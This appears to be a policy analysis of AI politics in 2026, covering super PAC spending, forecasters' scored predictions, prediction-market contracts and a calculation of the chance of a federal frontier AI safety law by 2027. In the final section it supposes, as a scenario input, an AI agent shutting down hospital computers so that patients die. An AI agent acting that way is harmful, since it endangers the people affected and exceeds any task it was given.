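Two networks of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates) fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.

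*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on candidates by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups favoring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups favoring stricter rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that put the total at $79 million across 68 seats. By either count, the groups favoring stricter rules spent at least as much as their opponents, although much of their money came from an AI company.

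Leading the Future did badly in the general election. It lost all three competitive races in which Gage says it took a side, including South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent a reported $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Groups in the populist camp, which wants to make AI money a political liability, claimed to have defeated all 11 of their targets. The two lists behind that figure both include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the correct total is ten people, nine of them Republicans.

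Democrats won nearly everywhere, so it is hard to attribute the results to campaign spending. Public First offers the best comparison because it backed candidates of both parties in pursuit of the same goals. In Gage's list, all four Democrats it backed won, and four of the five Republicans lost. The candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the money did. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Public First's Republican.

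Primaries are a better test, since both candidates belong to the same party. The largest contest was in June in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but voters still chose someone with similar views on AI.

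Hashim thinks members of Congress will now fear the industry's super PACs less. That seems right for Democrats, but a Republican senator who might vote to override a veto has more reason to worry about a primary than a general election. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and its losses in November are weak evidence of what it could do in a primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, so their next campaigns may be different.

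### Scoring the early predictions

The forecasters of late 2024 and early 2025 did well on the whole. The table compares their main predictions with events up to 6 December 2026.

| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, R Street | Trump repeals Biden's AI order | He revoked it on his first day | Right |
| Mintz | An order to review burdensome AI rules | Trump ordered such reviews within weeks | Right |
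| Roberts | No federal agency restricts AI development or use in 2025 | No cabinet department did | Right, at least for the departments |
| Skadden's lawyers | No comprehensive federal AI law soon, and states regulate instead | Congress passed none; California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws | Right |
| Landay | Less US regulation in 2025, with any new rules coming from Europe and the states | Washington cut back and California passed SB 53 | Right |
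| Werbach | "Industry self-regulation" becomes the catchphrase | Six companies signed an accord and Trump praised their "self-policing" | Right |
| Covington's lawyers | Congress keeps working on deepfakes | Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Right |
| Narayanan | A lighter touch but no major shift | Binding duties stayed rare, but Trump dropped the main one that Biden had started | Partly right |
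| Brookings, Roberts | Tighter technology export controls | Commerce dropped the diffusion rule and loosened chip sales to China, then restricted Fable 5 | Mostly wrong |
| Evenett and colleagues | An approach more sophisticated than some expected | Officials combined deregulation with case-by-case intervention | Too vague to score |

Seven of the ten predictions were right, but several were easy to make. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Congress rarely passes a comprehensive law on anything. Roberts deserves the most credit because he named a year and the exception that would prove him wrong. The prediction about export controls was also fairly specific, but it was wrong.

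Most forecasters did not foresee how hard the federal government would try to block state AI laws. R Street raised the possibility without predicting it. ML Strategies (2026) noted that Trump's December 2025 order made federal preemption an explicit goal after Congress had refused to pass it. Forecasters who expected the states to regulate were right because Trump's effort to stop them failed, and a different vote in July 2025 would have made several of them wrong.

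That vote is a reason to be wary of confident forecasts from people close to the subject. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls its author's complaint that AI safety advocates kept "losing every single major policy fight." Less than 24 hours later, the moratorium on state AI laws had been defeated.

### Prediction markets

Traders have bet on federal AI laws, though not quite on the question that matters here. On Kalshi, an American exchange, a contract pays $1 if a bill regulating AI becomes law by 1 January 2027. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives the terms. The law must do at least one of the following to products that use large language models:

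- forbid their creation
- limit how developers train them, for example by restricting the data or the number of parameters
- prevent certain uses, such as dealing with customers or acting on the web
- restrict Americans' use of foreign products, or sales of American products abroad

A law that only required developers to report incidents would probably not meet these terms, even though it would disprove the 2024 prediction. A ban on companion chatbots for children might meet them without addressing catastrophic risk. The price is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of a limited federal rule.

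ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* lists a contract priced at 17 cents in early June 2026, implying a 17% chance, down from an earlier 32 cents. Traders had bet only about $7,100 on it. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* shows a similar contract at 9% the same week on Polymarket, a larger crypto-based exchange. The terms in Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* require a bill "signed into federal law," so a law passed over a veto might not count. That small difference can hardly explain why one price was nearly twice the other. More likely, too few people were trading to bring the prices together.

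Robinhood's contract *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* ended near zero, at one cent, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not count. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the chance of a law preempting state AI rules by 3 January 2027 fell from 38% in a November 2025 copy of the market to 24% in a March 2026 copy. Manifold's terms are broad enough to count a law that only penalized states for regulating AI.

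All of these prices predate the election. The contracts will very probably resolve as "no" because the old Congress is about to end, so the result will be almost no help in predicting what happens in 2027.

In the boldest forecast for the new Congress, Hashim suspects that it will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and official approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign something unthinkable a year earlier, because Trump hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. The election justified more optimism than the same newsletter's June headline, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, but Hashim's forecast may be too optimistic. He wrote it the morning after the election, and a few months is very little time to settle a dispute over preemption and find four Republican senators.

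### An estimate for the end of 2027

The rough calculation below estimates the chance that a statute putting a binding safety duty on frontier developers will become law by 31 December 2027, and shows what that estimate depends on. The inputs are judgments based on the evidence so far, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

The chance that such a bill becomes law is *p* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *o*), where *p* is the chance that both chambers pass it, *s* is the chance that Trump then signs it or lets it become law unsigned, and *o* is the chance that Congress overrides a veto.

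A 50% chance of passage seems fair. Democrats control the agenda and need only four Republican senators, but they disagree among themselves and have just one year. The chance that Trump would sign the bill is perhaps 30%, since he has consistently opposed such rules but wants relief from state laws. If he vetoed it, the estimated chance of an override is 15%, because that would need about 30 House Republicans. The overall chance of enactment is therefore 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15), or about 20%.

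| Input | Low | Central | High | Chance of a law as this input alone goes from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers pass a bill | 35% | 50% | 70% | 14% to 28% |
| Trump signs it | 10% | 30% | 50% | 12% to 29% |
| Congress overrides a veto | 5% | 15% | 30% | 17% to 26% |

The chance is about 5% with every input at its low value and about 46% with every input at its high value. Trump's decision matters most, followed closely by passage in Congress. The polls affect these estimates only modestly, because voters who support rules but don't base their vote on them put little pressure on Congress or the president.

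These probabilities also depend on what the bill contains. Hashim's strict bill might have a 35% chance of passing Congress, a 10% chance of Trump's signature if it passed, and a 10% chance of an override if he vetoed it. That gives it about a 7% chance of becoming law. A short bill on incident reporting, with one national deadline in place of state ones, might have a 55% chance of passing, a 45% chance of being signed and a 20% chance of an override, or about a 31% chance of becoming law. Democrats who want a law in 2027 would therefore do better to start with the short bill, unless they think a later president will sign the strict one.

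If Congress attached the duty to the annual defense bill and Trump signed it in the first week of January 2028, the duty would miss the deadline and count as a failure in the estimate. An agency could also create a duty without a new statute, but the White House would have to approve a kind of rule it has avoided since 2025, so this possibility adds perhaps one percentage point.

A serious new incident would raise all three probabilities. Suppose that in spring 2027 an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died. The chance of passage might rise to 65%, of Trump signing to 40% and of Congress overriding a veto to 25%, for a combined chance of about 36%. The chance of Trump signing rises only a little because the shocks of 2026 produced voluntary programs and warnings but no binding rule. An incident with identifiable victims would probably affect Congress more than the attack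 on Hugging Face did, because victims made the TAKE IT DOWN Act so easy to pass.

The 20% estimate already allows for the possibility of such an incident. If the chance of one is one in four, the estimate for a year without one has to be about 15% for the weighted average to be 20%. A federal rule should therefore look somewhat less likely as 2027 goes on without an incident, even if nobody in Congress changes their mind.
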